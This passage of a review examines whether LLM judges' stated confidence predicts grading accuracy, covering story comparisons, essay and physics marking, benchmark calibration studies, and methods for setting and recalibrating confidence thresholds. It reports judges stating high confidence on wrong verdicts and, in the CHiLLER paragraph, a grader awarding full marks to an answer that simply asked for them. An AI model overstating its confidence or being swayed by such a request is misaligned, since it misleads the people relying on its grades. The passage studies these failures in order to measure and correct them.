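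The most favourable result comes from a study of fiction, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026). A GPT-5 judge read a reference story and two others, chose which of the two had the more similar narrative, and stated its confidence from 1 to 5. Two people independently answered the same question for each of 100 such sets.

The judge agreed with the people 81.0% of the time. Agreement was 92.8% on the 69 sets where it stated the top confidence, 5, so it was about 55% on the other 31, which is close to guessing. Separating only top confidence from anything lower gives an AUROC of about 0.76. That is well above any of the averages for student answers, and above the roughly 0.67 that the same calculation gives for GPT-4.1 on JudgeBench.

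Because of this result, Thennal D K and Hatzel kept only verdicts with a confidence of 5 in the rest of their work with the judge. They warn that this filter probably favours easier comparisons, and their figures support this. When the reference story and one candidate came from the same model and the other candidate came from a person, the judge and both people always agreed. When the three stories came from three different models, the judge agreed with people 68% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 76% of the time. The judge's confidence may have mostly separated obvious comparisons from close ones. That is useful for deciding which verdicts to trust, but it is easier than spotting mistakes among comparisons that look equally hard. The sample is also small, with only 31 sets below top confidence.

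### Marks on a longer scale

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, asked three frontier models to mark psychology assignments from three British universities on the usual scale from 0 to 100. While choosing their prompts, they ran each model on 153 assignments with 27 different prompts, which gave about 4,100 marks per model, each with a stated confidence from 0 to 100. They then compared the confidence with the error, measured as the distance between the model's mark and the human one. If confidence were informative, it would correlate negatively with error.

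| Judge | Mean confidence | Range | Most common value | Correlation with error | STEF multiplier at the most common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 42–78 | 62 | −0.001 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.5 | 63–95 | 78 | 0.113 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9 | 75–95 | 85 | 0.049 | 1.0 |

Each model's stated confidence stayed within its own narrow range, whatever the assignment. Claude gave the value 62 in 56% of its replies. None of the models had smaller errors when its stated confidence was higher. GPT-5.4's errors were slightly larger, but the effect is tiny, and 27 marks for the same assignment are not independent evidence. Corsi and colleagues left the confidence figures out of the rest of their analysis and weighted each model by its measured accuracy when they combined the three models' marks.

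The last column shows what STEF's multiplier would do with these numbers. If all three models gave an essay a mark of 65, each with its most common confidence, the adjusted marks would be 32.5 from Claude, 52 from GPT-5.4 and 65 from Gemini. The differences would come entirely from the confidence each model usually states. Claude's confidence never reached 85, so all its marks would fall by at least a fifth, even though its errors were about as large as those of the other two models.

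All three models also look overconfident, though this is uncertain without a definition of a "right" mark. On a separate set of 608 assignments, their marks were identical to the human mark about 16% of the time and within three marks of it about a third of the time. They put the assignment in the same degree class as the human marker in 42% to 44% of cases. Even by the degree-class standard, the most generous of the three, Claude's average confidence of 60 was too high, and Gemini's 88 was about twice its accuracy.

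Some of the error may lie in the human marks. Each assignment had only one official mark, and Corsi and colleagues cite studies in which the correlation between two human markers was as low as 0.47. No judge could predict the arbitrary part of a marker's grade, so even an ideal confidence figure would have a limited correlation with error on such essays, though that correlation should still have been better than zero.

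Confidence can still be useful when the grading scale is long. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) describes a system that labelled its confidence in each part of an exam as high, medium or low. In one exam, its marks differed from the official marks by an average of 6.0% for high-confidence parts and 17.0% for the other parts. In another exam, the figures were 9.8% and 28.2%.

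In a third exam with 1,898 parts, 1,724 (91%) had high-confidence grades that the system had not flagged for review. If all of these grades had been accepted, 87 (5%) would have been off by more than one point. This coverage is far higher than the 20% or less that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found at the same error rate, but the physics exam counted a mark off by exactly one point as acceptable, and a yes-or-no verdict has no such margin. The comparison is also weak evidence of how much the flags contributed, because a grader with few large errors can reach a 5% rate without any useful flags. The physics researchers recommend using the flags only to decide what a human examiner should look at first.

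*CHiLLER* (2026) describes a short-answer grader fine-tuned on teachers' marks. It matched the teacher's mark exactly on 82.1% of the answers it was confident enough to accept, and on 34.5% of those it passed to the teacher. This is a strong separation, though it may reflect the training more than what a judge can report when simply asked. *CHiLLER* also reports that, before enough training, the grader gave full marks with maximum confidence to an answer that merely asked for them, an error that a multiplier would not catch.

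### Research tasks without an answer key

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used the most recent judges in these studies. In August 2026, nine models carried out 178 requests, such as analyzing laboratory data, that users had sent to a commercial research assistant. Three judges (gpt-5.6-sol, grok-4.5 and qwen3.8-max) then opened the resulting files, scored the work from 0 to 10, decided whether the scientist who had asked for it would be fully satisfied, and stated their confidence from 0 to 1.

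The judges were nearly always confident. Their average confidence levels were 0.92, 0.86 and 0.83, and only 72 of 4,806 assessments (1.5%) had a confidence below 0.7. No person graded the work, so we can't tell how often this confidence was justified. However, the judges split two to one on the scientist's satisfaction for 560 of the 1,602 pieces of work.

In each of these cases at least one judge was wrong, so at least 12% of all the answers were wrong. An average confidence of about 0.87 is just compatible with that minimum, so the disagreement alone doesn't prove overconfidence across the panel. The results for gpt-5.6-sol are more worrying, because it disagreed with both other judges on 336 pieces of work, or 21%, compared with 10% for qwen3.8-max and 4% for grok-4.5. If the other two judges were right in those cases, the most confident judge was also the least accurate. But two judges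 can make the same mistake, and Brueckner and colleagues rightly refuse to treat the majority as the truth. The stated confidence also covered the whole assessment, including the scores, so it doesn't exactly measure confidence in the answer about satisfaction.

Confidence tended to be higher for worse work, with a rank correlation of −0.34 between confidence and score (−1 would mean a perfectly reversed order). This is probably because failures are easy to recognise. Nearly half of the attempts left no output file, and a judge needs little expertise to see that such an attempt failed. Deciding whether a finished analysis uses the right statistical method is much harder. Differences between the judges could also explain part of the correlation, since gpt-5.6-sol was both the most confident and the strictest. If the figure pools all three judges, it would be negative even if each judge's confidence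 were unrelated to quality.

With a pattern like this, a confidence multiplier would lower the scores of good work more than those of bad work. A linear multiplier would leave a hopeless attempt with nearly all of its few points, while a careful analysis would lose more because it is harder to check. STEF's steps would reduce this effect because they treat all confidence above 0.85 the same, and its lowest tier would apply to at most 1.5% of the assessments.

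### Confidence after harmless rewording

A judge's confidence should not change when rewording leaves the meaning the same. Zhou, Chang and Wu (2025) tested this in *ConfProBench* with 14 models that can read both text and images. The models judged individual steps in solutions to 1,200 school and competition problems in science and maths. They stated the probability that each step was correct, and Zhou and colleagues converted this into a confidence in the verdict.

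They then changed the material without changing its meaning. In a third of the problems they replaced ordinary words in the solution with synonyms, in another third they rearranged the sentences, and in the rest they altered the accompanying image, for example by rotating it or inverting its colours. People checked every change. Depending on the model, confidence moved by more than 0.01 on 16% to 62% of the steps, and when it moved, the average shift was 0.05 to 0.13. It moved by more than 0.2 on 0.04% to 9.1% of the steps. Confidence moved most when the sentences were rearranged. Some of this movement may be ordinary variation between calls rather than an effect of the changes.

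Such shifts hardly matter to a reader who only wants to know whether a judge is fairly sure, but they can change a score substantially if the multiplier has steps and the confidence lies near a threshold.

A judge's confidence can be stable under rewording without separating correct steps from faulty ones. A judge that always stated 0.9, for example, would pass the rewording test perfectly. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had one of the steadiest confidences, which changed on only 16% of the steps, but the probability it gave for a step being correct was, on average, only 0.03 higher for correct steps than for faulty ones. Gemini-2.5-flash changed its confidence on 39% of the steps, yet its average probability was 0.48 higher for correct steps than for faulty ones.

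ConfProBench also offers an indirect look at how confident the judges were when they were wrong. Zhou and colleagues print separate calibration errors for two groups, which they describe as correct and incorrect steps. That description can't be quite right. Gemini-2.5-flash has an error of 88 points on the "incorrect" group, which would mean that it missed nearly every faulty step, but its overall classification score is far too high for that. The numbers do fit if the groups are right and wrong *verdicts*. On that reading, the average confidences were as follows:

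| Judge | When right | When wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 90% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91% | 90% |
| MiniCPM-V-2 6 | 83% | 85% |

The stronger models were less confident when they were wrong, but still very confident. STEF would give GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-flash full credit at their average confidence, whether their verdicts were right or wrong. GPT-4o's average wrong verdict would lose a fifth of its score. A threshold at 0.93 might work better for GPT-4.1, but it would be useless for GPT-4o, whose average confidence is below 0.93 even when it is right.

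### Why the results differ

The form of the verdict may partly explain why the results differ, but it can't be the main reason. The worst result, from Corsi and colleagues, came from marks out of 100, and the best came from a choice between two stories. Confidence is also easier to define for a choice than for a mark on a long scale. But confidence worked well on the physics exams, which were also marked on a scale, and Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found only a weak link using the simplest possible verdict.

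The mix of easy and hard items is a better explanation. Confidence can separate right from wrong verdicts only if the judge can tell which items it is likely to get wrong. The story comparisons ranged from obvious to nearly tied, and GPT-5 could apparently tell the obvious ones from the close ones. JudgeBench consists of pairs chosen because the error is subtle, and a judge that overlooks the error has no reason to report low confidence. A good AUROC on one set of items is therefore weak evidence of a good AUROC on a set with fewer easy cases.

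The kind of mistake also matters. In the essay study, all three models gave marks that were too close to the middle, so weak assignments got too much and strong ones too little. When Corsi and colleagues had the models mark 165 assignments five times each, Claude's repeated marks for an assignment typically differed by less than a tenth of a mark, and GPT-5.4's by less than one mark. Yet their marks differed from the human marks by about seven on average. A judge that applies the wrong standard this consistently has no wavering to report when it states its confidence. In a physics problem, by contrast, the judge may notice that it can't read a line or follow a derivation. This is a guess about why the physics flags worked, but it would explain why confidence can be informative about one set of marks and not another.

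Larger models tend to do somewhat better on the same task, but not reliably. In the tests with student answers, ECE fell from 0.197 for the small models to 0.142 for the large ones, and AUROC rose by between 0.02 and 0.07. In ConfProBench, however, the ECE of the Qwen2.5-VL models fell from 23 points at 3 billion parameters to 7 points at 32 billion, then rose to 12 points at 72 billion. More reasoning made little difference. GPT-OSS-120B's AUROC varied by no more than 0.014 between low, medium and high reasoning effort on the same collection. Size is not the main factor either. The confidence of the three frontier models that marked essays did not indicate whether their grades were right, while the confidence of much smaller models gave at least a weak signal on short science answers.

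It is less clear how well the newest models' stated confidence tracks their grading accuracy. K-Bench uses judges from 2026 but has no human labels to check their confidence against. The physics and *CHiLLER* results are also from the second half of 2026, but they concern complete grading systems rather than a model simply asked for a confidence number. Hsiao, who studies recent commercial models as judges, describes the earlier evidence on stated confidence as mixed. Tests in which models answer questions instead of grading suggest that overconfidence persists. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares eight models on a set of exam questions with images, and all of them, including Claude Sonnet 5, were overconfident on average. But a model that answers better may also notice more errors when it grades, so these tests can't replace a direct test of confidence in grading.

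Grading database queries probably falls between grading physics problems and grading essays. A missing filter is easy to check, like a definite step in a physics problem. Misunderstanding what the company means by "sales" is more like the essay case, because a judge that makes the same mistake will grade every such query wrongly and with full confidence. Arif and Singh's thresholds could work for the first kind of error and fail for the second, and their published averages don't separate the two.

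## Why do models' stated confidences run high and bunch together?

Most research on stated confidence is about models that answer questions, not judges. The findings are relevant to judges because a verdict also answers a question, such as "Is this query correct?" But a judge usually chooses among a few verdicts and evaluates someone else's work, so the effects may differ in size.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, summarizes two papers that much later work builds on. In 2023, Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues found that stated confidence could be better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback, but was still too high when they simply asked for it. In 2024, Miao Xiong and colleagues found that calibration stayed poor across many ways of asking. Since then, the best models have become well calibrated on some tests,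 and a few even state too little confidence, but the same model can still be badly overconfident on another test.

### How high the numbers run

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 questions with four options each to 15 frontier models. The questions were of four kinds: imagining how objects move, exact calculation, recalling a particular word from a well-known book, and facts no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

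The benchmark's baseline is 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and states 25% each time. Five models did worse than that, but the baseline is a harsh comparison, because even the perfectly calibrated judge in the earlier example, which always stated 0.7, scored 0.21. Flash-Lite's result is poor even allowing for that, since stating 50% every time gives 0.25 whatever the answers are.

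A more informative test compares a model's stated confidence with a constant confidence equal to its own accuracy. Most of the judges of student answers failed this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so the constant would score 0.143, and the model clearly beat it. The choice of questions probably helped, since nearly all the models found the calculations easy and it is easy to recognise that the colour of a kiosk is a guess. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, and its confidence in its essay marks had no correlation with its errors. A good result on quiz questions is therefore weak evidence about a model's confidence as a judge.

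In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) show that calibration varies widely with the type of question. They tested twelve models on tasks including multiple-choice medical questions (MedQA) and short factual questions without options (SimpleQA). ECE ranged from 2.6% to 14.2% on MedQA and from 49.0% to 84.2% on SimpleQA. The last column of the table again estimates average confidence by adding accuracy and ECE.

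| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | Implied confidence on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 3.5% | 21.4% | 70.5% | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.8% | 10.6% | 8.9% | 84.2% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 2.6% | 29.9% | 52.7% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.8% | 3.3% | 17.6% | 49.0% | 67% |

GPT-4o's accuracy was 70 points lower on the factual questions than on the medical ones, but its confidence barely changed, at about 92% on the factual questions and between 88% and 95% on the medical ones. It looked well calibrated in medicine largely because the questions were easy for it, the same effect that Radharapu and colleagues saw with judges. DeepSeek-V3.2's confidence was lower on the factual questions, but not nearly low enough to match its drop in accuracy.

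Newer models still differ widely in the confidence they state. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six AI agents 41 finance questions, three times each, and folders of documents that contained the answers. When the folders held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence on all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5%, and was right on 82.9%. Claude Fable 5 was right on 95% of the answers where it stated at least 90% confidence, and on 65% of those where it stated 80% to 89%. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, so GPT-5.6-sol's overconfidence may be smaller than it appears. However, grading errors can't explain why Claude Fable 5 used a range of confidence and GPT-5.6-sol did not.

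In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. After an audit, 87 remained. The average forecast was 61.7%, but the model settled only nine of them (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% every time.

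The forecasts still ranked the conjectures somewhat usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 0.75, and five of the other 70. With only nine successes, the AUROC is quite uncertain. The design also inflates the overconfidence somewhat, because a model that picks the problems it gives the highest forecasts will tend to pick those where it has overestimated its chances. A forecast made before any work also differs from confidence in a finished verdict.

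Dividing all the forecasts by six would lower their average to 0.103 without changing their order. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a correction fitted to labelled data cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032, depending on the model.

### A few round numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions about general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions, and to state their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95 and was right on 85% of those questions.

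Some bunching is harmless. People also round to multiples of five when they don't know an exact figure, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out, and listeners take such numbers as approximate. GPT-5.2's AUROC was 0.88 even though 85% of its replies gave one of three confidence values. A few values can be enough to separate correct answers from wrong ones if the model uses the lower values mainly for its mistakes.

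The confidence a model states seems to depend partly on which numbers it usually produces, though. When Dai and Wang changed the scale to run from 60 to 100, the replies stayed clustered near the top. A 95 on that scale is equivalent to 87.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 100, so it should express less confidence. A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than 0 to 100. On a measure of how fully confidence uses the available information about errors, where 1 is ideal, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. Dai and Wang describe the effect of scales on AI judges as unexplored.

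Small models can state nearly the same high confidence for almost every answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, registered hypotheses in advance and asked seven models 524 trivia questions. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence on 91.7% of the questions, but they answered only 59% to 76% correctly.

Cacioli calls this a failure of validity rather than calibration. You can correct a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high, but not one that is stuck at 30. The validity test borrows from personality questionnaires, where psychologists check that a person's answers are meaningful before scoring them. All seven models failed the test, which rejects a model if more than 95% of its stated confidences fall on the same side of 50%, or if it states high confidence on nearly all of its wrong answers.

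The distinction is useful, but drawing the line at 50% makes this version of the test too strict for some purposes. The earlier example of a judge that states 0.95 on right verdicts and 0.90 on wrong ones would fail, even though a threshold between the two values would separate every error from the right verdicts. The seven models' confidences did carry a little information, with AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683, but it came from the few replies below the ceiling, so it would help with only a small share of grades.

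Replacing the numbers with ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", did not help. With the categories, five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, apparently because the instructions about confidence disrupted their answers. A company that adds a confidence field to a small judge model's prompt should therefore check that the verdicts haven't changed.

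### Different wording, different confidence

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the question about confidence. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered the same 99 trivia questions. In a separate call, each model stated the probability that its answer was correct. Meyer and colleagues then asked again in different words, and once more for the probability that the answer was *wrong*, which they subtracted from 1.

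The stated confidence moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

Some of this movement may not come from the wording, because confidence also varies when a model gets the same question twice. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports a typical spread of 0.021 for a Claude model on one benchmark and 0.127 on another. But in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence was less robust to changes in the confidence question than to changes in the answer prompt, and models of up to 32 billion parameters had more trouble than larger ones.

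Some changes to a prompt's wording reduce overconfidence. Wu and colleagues asked five models for three candidate answers to each factual question, with a probability for each, and used the most probable one. On a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, all five models did better this way than when asked directly, and Llama-3.3-70B improved from −2.97 to −0.25. A judge could be asked for a probability for each possible verdict, which would make it assess the alternatives. However, Wu and colleagues tested the method only on answering questions, not on judging.

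Chat models also state more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own earlier reply than when the same answer appears in the user's message, according to a summary in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes the comparison.

A judge grades someone else's work, which should reduce this bias, but it then states confidence in its own verdict, which should bring the bias back. One could test this by showing the model its verdict in a new conversation, as if another grader had written it, and asking how likely the verdict is to be right.

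### What the number measures

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that the probabilities Gemma 3 27B gave to the tokens of its answers explained only 10% of the variation in its stated confidence. This suggests that the model does not simply read its confidence off those probabilities.

Kumaran and colleagues traced how a model produces its stated confidence by intervening in its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally for each piece of text. As the model processes the end of an answer, it computes an assessment of how well the answer fits the question. It stores this assessment at the line break after the answer, before any request for a confidence number appears. When it later writes the number, it retrieves the stored assessment instead of evaluating the question and answer again. When the researchers copied the activations at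 that line break from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed.

The stated number therefore reflects an assessment that already exists inside the model, but that assessment could still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared two patterns in the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, and the other predicted how much confidence it would state. The two patterns were almost unrelated, so the models held usable information about their own accuracy that barely influenced the number they wrote.

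Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, offers a way to reconcile these findings. Models answered questions and stated their confidence, then later saw each answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". In eight combinations of model and dataset, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for confidence categories and 0.20 for numerical confidence, but only 0.02 for token probabilities.

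If a model simply withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence will predict its decision to answer more accurately than it predicts correctness. That pattern alone doesn't prove that confidence measures something other than the chance of being correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but was nearly useless for predicting correctness. This suggests that a stated confidence of 0.95 partly reflects the model's willingness to stand by its answer. A judge's stated confidence could therefore be a better guide to whether it would repeat its grade than to whether a person would agree with that grade.

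It may be better to ask a judge for its confidence separately than in the same reply as its verdict, as STEF does. In one of Miao and Ungar's models, the patterns for accuracy and confidence were weakly aligned when the model only rated its chances, with a similarity of up to 0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1. They were strongly opposed, at −0.63, when the model had to solve the problem and rate itself in the same reply.

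Tests of the actual numbers don't clearly support that advice. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia study, DeepSeek Flash had an AUROC of 0.956 when it gave its confidence with its answer and 0.920 when asked afterwards, while Claude Sonnet 5 had 0.937 and 0.959. Each model made fewer than ten mistakes, so neither difference is strong evidence. Wu and colleagues found that a separate question improved ECE but had mixed effects on their own score. Anyone building a judge would have to test both methods on their own grades.

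### Training that rewards a sure tone

The usual explanation for inflated confidence is that people prefer answers that sound sure, so training on their preferences teaches models to sound sure. Miao and Ungar's figures for models before and after they were trained to follow instructions fit this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was between 19% and 52% before this training, depending on the dataset and run, and 88% after it. Qwen2.5-7B's rose from between 59% and 67% to 88%. Part of the rise may be justified, since such training can also make answers more accurate, but greater accuracy seems unlikely to explain most of it.

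Human preferences are probably not the only cause. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested open models after successive stages of training, using 22,267 questions at each stage. Confident errors grew after training on example answers, again after training on preferences, and again after training with rewards for answers that a program could check. The study measured token probabilities, so it doesn't directly explain stated confidence, but it suggests that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to prevent overconfidence. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right doesn't train a model to report doubt accurately.

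The inflation seems to come from a fairly small part of the model. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found a small set of components that raised stated confidence on wrong answers in two models with 3 billion parameters. Adjusting ten of these components cut expected calibration error (ECE) on one set of factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111 in one model and from 0.570 to 0.018 in the other. In the second model, however, another setting had a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 instead of 0.161), so the setting that brought confidence closest to accuracy had also removed some information about which answers were wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest later training as a possible origin of these components but did not test this.

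More training can also reduce the problem. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training Llama-3-8B to state calibrated confidence cut the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy from 52 percentage points to 4.5. The model did this mainly by giving its wrong answers low confidence, rather than by lowering every number equally.

Cacioli fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to state better confidence, and the result depended on the training examples. The first attempt used only questions for which the model's most frequent answer in ten tries was correct, so nearly all the examples paired an answer with a confidence of 95%. The model's AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. A second attempt, which Cacioli had not planned in advance, added questions that the model usually got wrong, mostly with a confidence of 5%. This raised the AUROC to 0.774 on new questions. But the model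 then answered only 49.7% of them correctly, down from 57.2%, and nearly all its confidence values were either 5% or 95%. With such a judge, STEF's middle tier would rarely apply, and its multiplier would leave nearly every score unchanged or cut it in half.

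## How should the thresholds be set against human labels?

Arif and Singh chose STEF's two confidence thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, using a sample of real queries that developers had labelled for correctness. They kept the pair that gave the highest correlation between the tiers of the final score and the developers' labels. They report neither the number of queries nor the correlation, so we can't tell whether 0.85 did much better than 0.80 or 0.90. They didn't use the labels to choose the multipliers, 0.8 and 0.5, which reflect how large a cut they wanted. But the final score depends on the multipliers, so with different ones the same procedure might have picked different thresholds.

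A high correlation means that queries with higher scores tend to be the ones the developers consider correct. It doesn't mean that the scores are at the right level, because subtracting 20 points from every score would leave the correlation unchanged. Correlation also doesn't count passing a bad query as worse than failing a good one, even though that difference is the reason for the penalty. Rare tiers also have little effect on it. If only one query in 50 has a confidence below 0.65, moving the lower threshold changes very few scores, so the "best" value depends on a handful of queries.

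Any search for thresholds can overfit by picking up accidents of the sample. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time whatever confidence it states, and someone sorts 200 of its labelled grades into ten bands of 20. A particular band has only a 7% chance of containing at least 19 right grades, but there is a 51% chance that at least one of the ten bands will. A search for the most reliable tier would tend to pick that band, even though its accuracy on new queries would be 80%. Arif and Singh describe their sample as held out, but a sample used to choose the thresholds can't also be used to test them.

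Corsi and colleagues used human marks to choose among 27 marking prompts, but had only 27 to 87 complete assignments per university. For the same model, correlations between two universities' prompt rankings ranged from −0.61 to 0.53, and the researchers suspected that the top prompt at each university partly reflected noise. They therefore chose one prompt per model using the assignments from all three universities together, and tested it on 608 other assignments.

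### Choosing a threshold for a target error rate

A more direct method starts from the share of wrong grades that the user can tolerate. (The next section discusses how the costs of errors determine that share.) The user collects labelled grades, tries thresholds from high to low, and keeps the lowest one at which the accepted grades still meet the target. Here is an invented example with 200 labelled grades from a judge that only ever states four confidence values:

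| Threshold | Accepted grades | Wrong | Error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 140 | 6 | 4.3% | 70% |
| 0.85 | 180 | 12 | 6.7% | 90% |
| 0.70 | 200 | 20 | 10.0% | 100% |

With a target of 5%, the user would accept grades with a confidence of at least 0.90 and send the other 30% to a person. This result is easier to interpret than a correlation, and anyone can check it on new data.

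There are two common ways to check a threshold. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), a study of models that sort support requests, tries thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on one labelled sample, then tests the chosen one once on a second. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* divides a single sample into ten parts, chooses the threshold on nine and applies it to the tenth, then repeats this with each part held out in turn. If no threshold reaches the target on the nine parts, the study counts coverage on the tenth as zero. The ten-part method makes better use of scarce labels, but it tests ten slightly different thresholds rather than the one finally used.

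### Recalibrating the confidence first

You can correct the confidence values instead of moving the threshold. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes three methods that need only the stated confidence and a record of which verdicts were right.

*Histogram binning* replaces each confidence with the accuracy of the band it falls in. In the example, the judge stated 0.70 for 20 grades and got 12 of them right, so 0.70 becomes 0.60. *Isotonic regression* is similar, but it keeps the corrected confidences in the same order as the stated ones, allowing ties. If the judge had been right on 48 of 60 grades at 0.90 and on 36 of 40 at 0.85, isotonic regression would merge the two groups and correct both confidences to 0.84, their combined accuracy.

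*Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve with two parameters, *a* and *b*:

$$c_{\text{new}} = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \operatorname{logit}(c) + b\bigr), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The logit turns a probability into log-odds, and σ turns it back. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the confidence stays the same. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.99 becomes 0.91, which is the kind of correction an overconfident judge needs. A stated confidence of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so it must first be lowered to something like 0.99.

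Two papers give conflicting advice on which calibration method to use. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* prefers isotonic regression, because the number a model writes in a confidence field isn't one of its internal log-odds values. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that Platt scaling was the most robust default and that isotonic regression overfit when the scores took only a few distinct values. Those scores combined several judges' verdicts, but stated confidence also clusters at a few values.

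The number of labels behind each confidence value probably matters more than the method. If a judge states only four values, isotonic regression amounts to measuring the accuracy at each one, which works well with 80 labels per value and badly with five. The histogram code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* requires at least ten grades per band, but its isotonic regression has no minimum. Even ten grades give only a rough estimate. When labels are scarce, Platt scaling seems safer because it fits only two numbers.

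Recalibration rarely changes which grades a threshold search accepts, because all three methods normally keep the order of the grades or create ties. But it changes the scores under fixed thresholds like STEF's. In the example, grades with a stated confidence of 0.70 would keep 80% of their score under STEF, but only half after the confidence is corrected to 0.60.

### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

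At the 0.90 threshold in the example, six of 140 grades were wrong, an error rate of 4.3%, but the true rate could easily be 7%. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) deals with this by requiring an upper bound on the error rate to meet the target. Its judges choose the better of two outputs, and a verdict counts as right if it matches the majority of human labellers.

The user picks a tolerable rate of disagreement with humans, α, and a tolerable risk that the procedure fails, δ. The procedure then finds a threshold λ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

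$$P\bigl(\text{judge agrees with humans} \mid c \ge \lambda\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

If α and δ are both 0.1, at least nine in ten labelled samples should lead to a threshold above which the judge agrees with humans at least 90% of the time. The search has four steps:

1. Before looking at the labels, list the thresholds to try, from high to low.
2. At each threshold, count the accepted grades *n* and the wrong ones *k*.
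3. Find the highest true error rate *R* that would still produce *k* or fewer errors with probability δ:

$$R^{+} = \sup\bigl\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\bigr\}$$

4. Keep going down as long as this bound is no higher than α, and use the last threshold that passed.

With δ = 0.05, the bounds for the thresholds in the invented example are 7.7%, 8.3%, 10.6% and 14.2%. If the target is 10%, the search stops at 0.90 and accepts 70% of the grades, while a search based on the observed error rate would accept all of them. If the target is 5%, no threshold passes, and 200 labels are too few for this judge.

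Trying many thresholds would normally require a stricter test for each one. Testing them in a fixed order, from the highest down, avoids this. The search can only go wrong if it passes the first threshold whose true error rate is above the target, and the bound limits the chance of that to δ. The starting threshold needs enough grades above it. With only ten, the bound on the error rate is 26% even if all ten are right, so the search stops at the first threshold if the target is lower than that.

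The test works with any measure of confidence, but a poor one means low coverage. On AlpacaEval, a set of answers to general instructions, GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence did badly, with an AUROC of 0.550 and an ECE of 0.215. Jung and colleagues therefore built a measure called *Simulated Annotators*. They show the judge five examples of one person's preferences and ask which output this person would prefer, then repeat this with examples from four other people. The confidence is the average probability the judge gives the winning output. This raised AUROC to 0.723 and cut ECE to 0.095.

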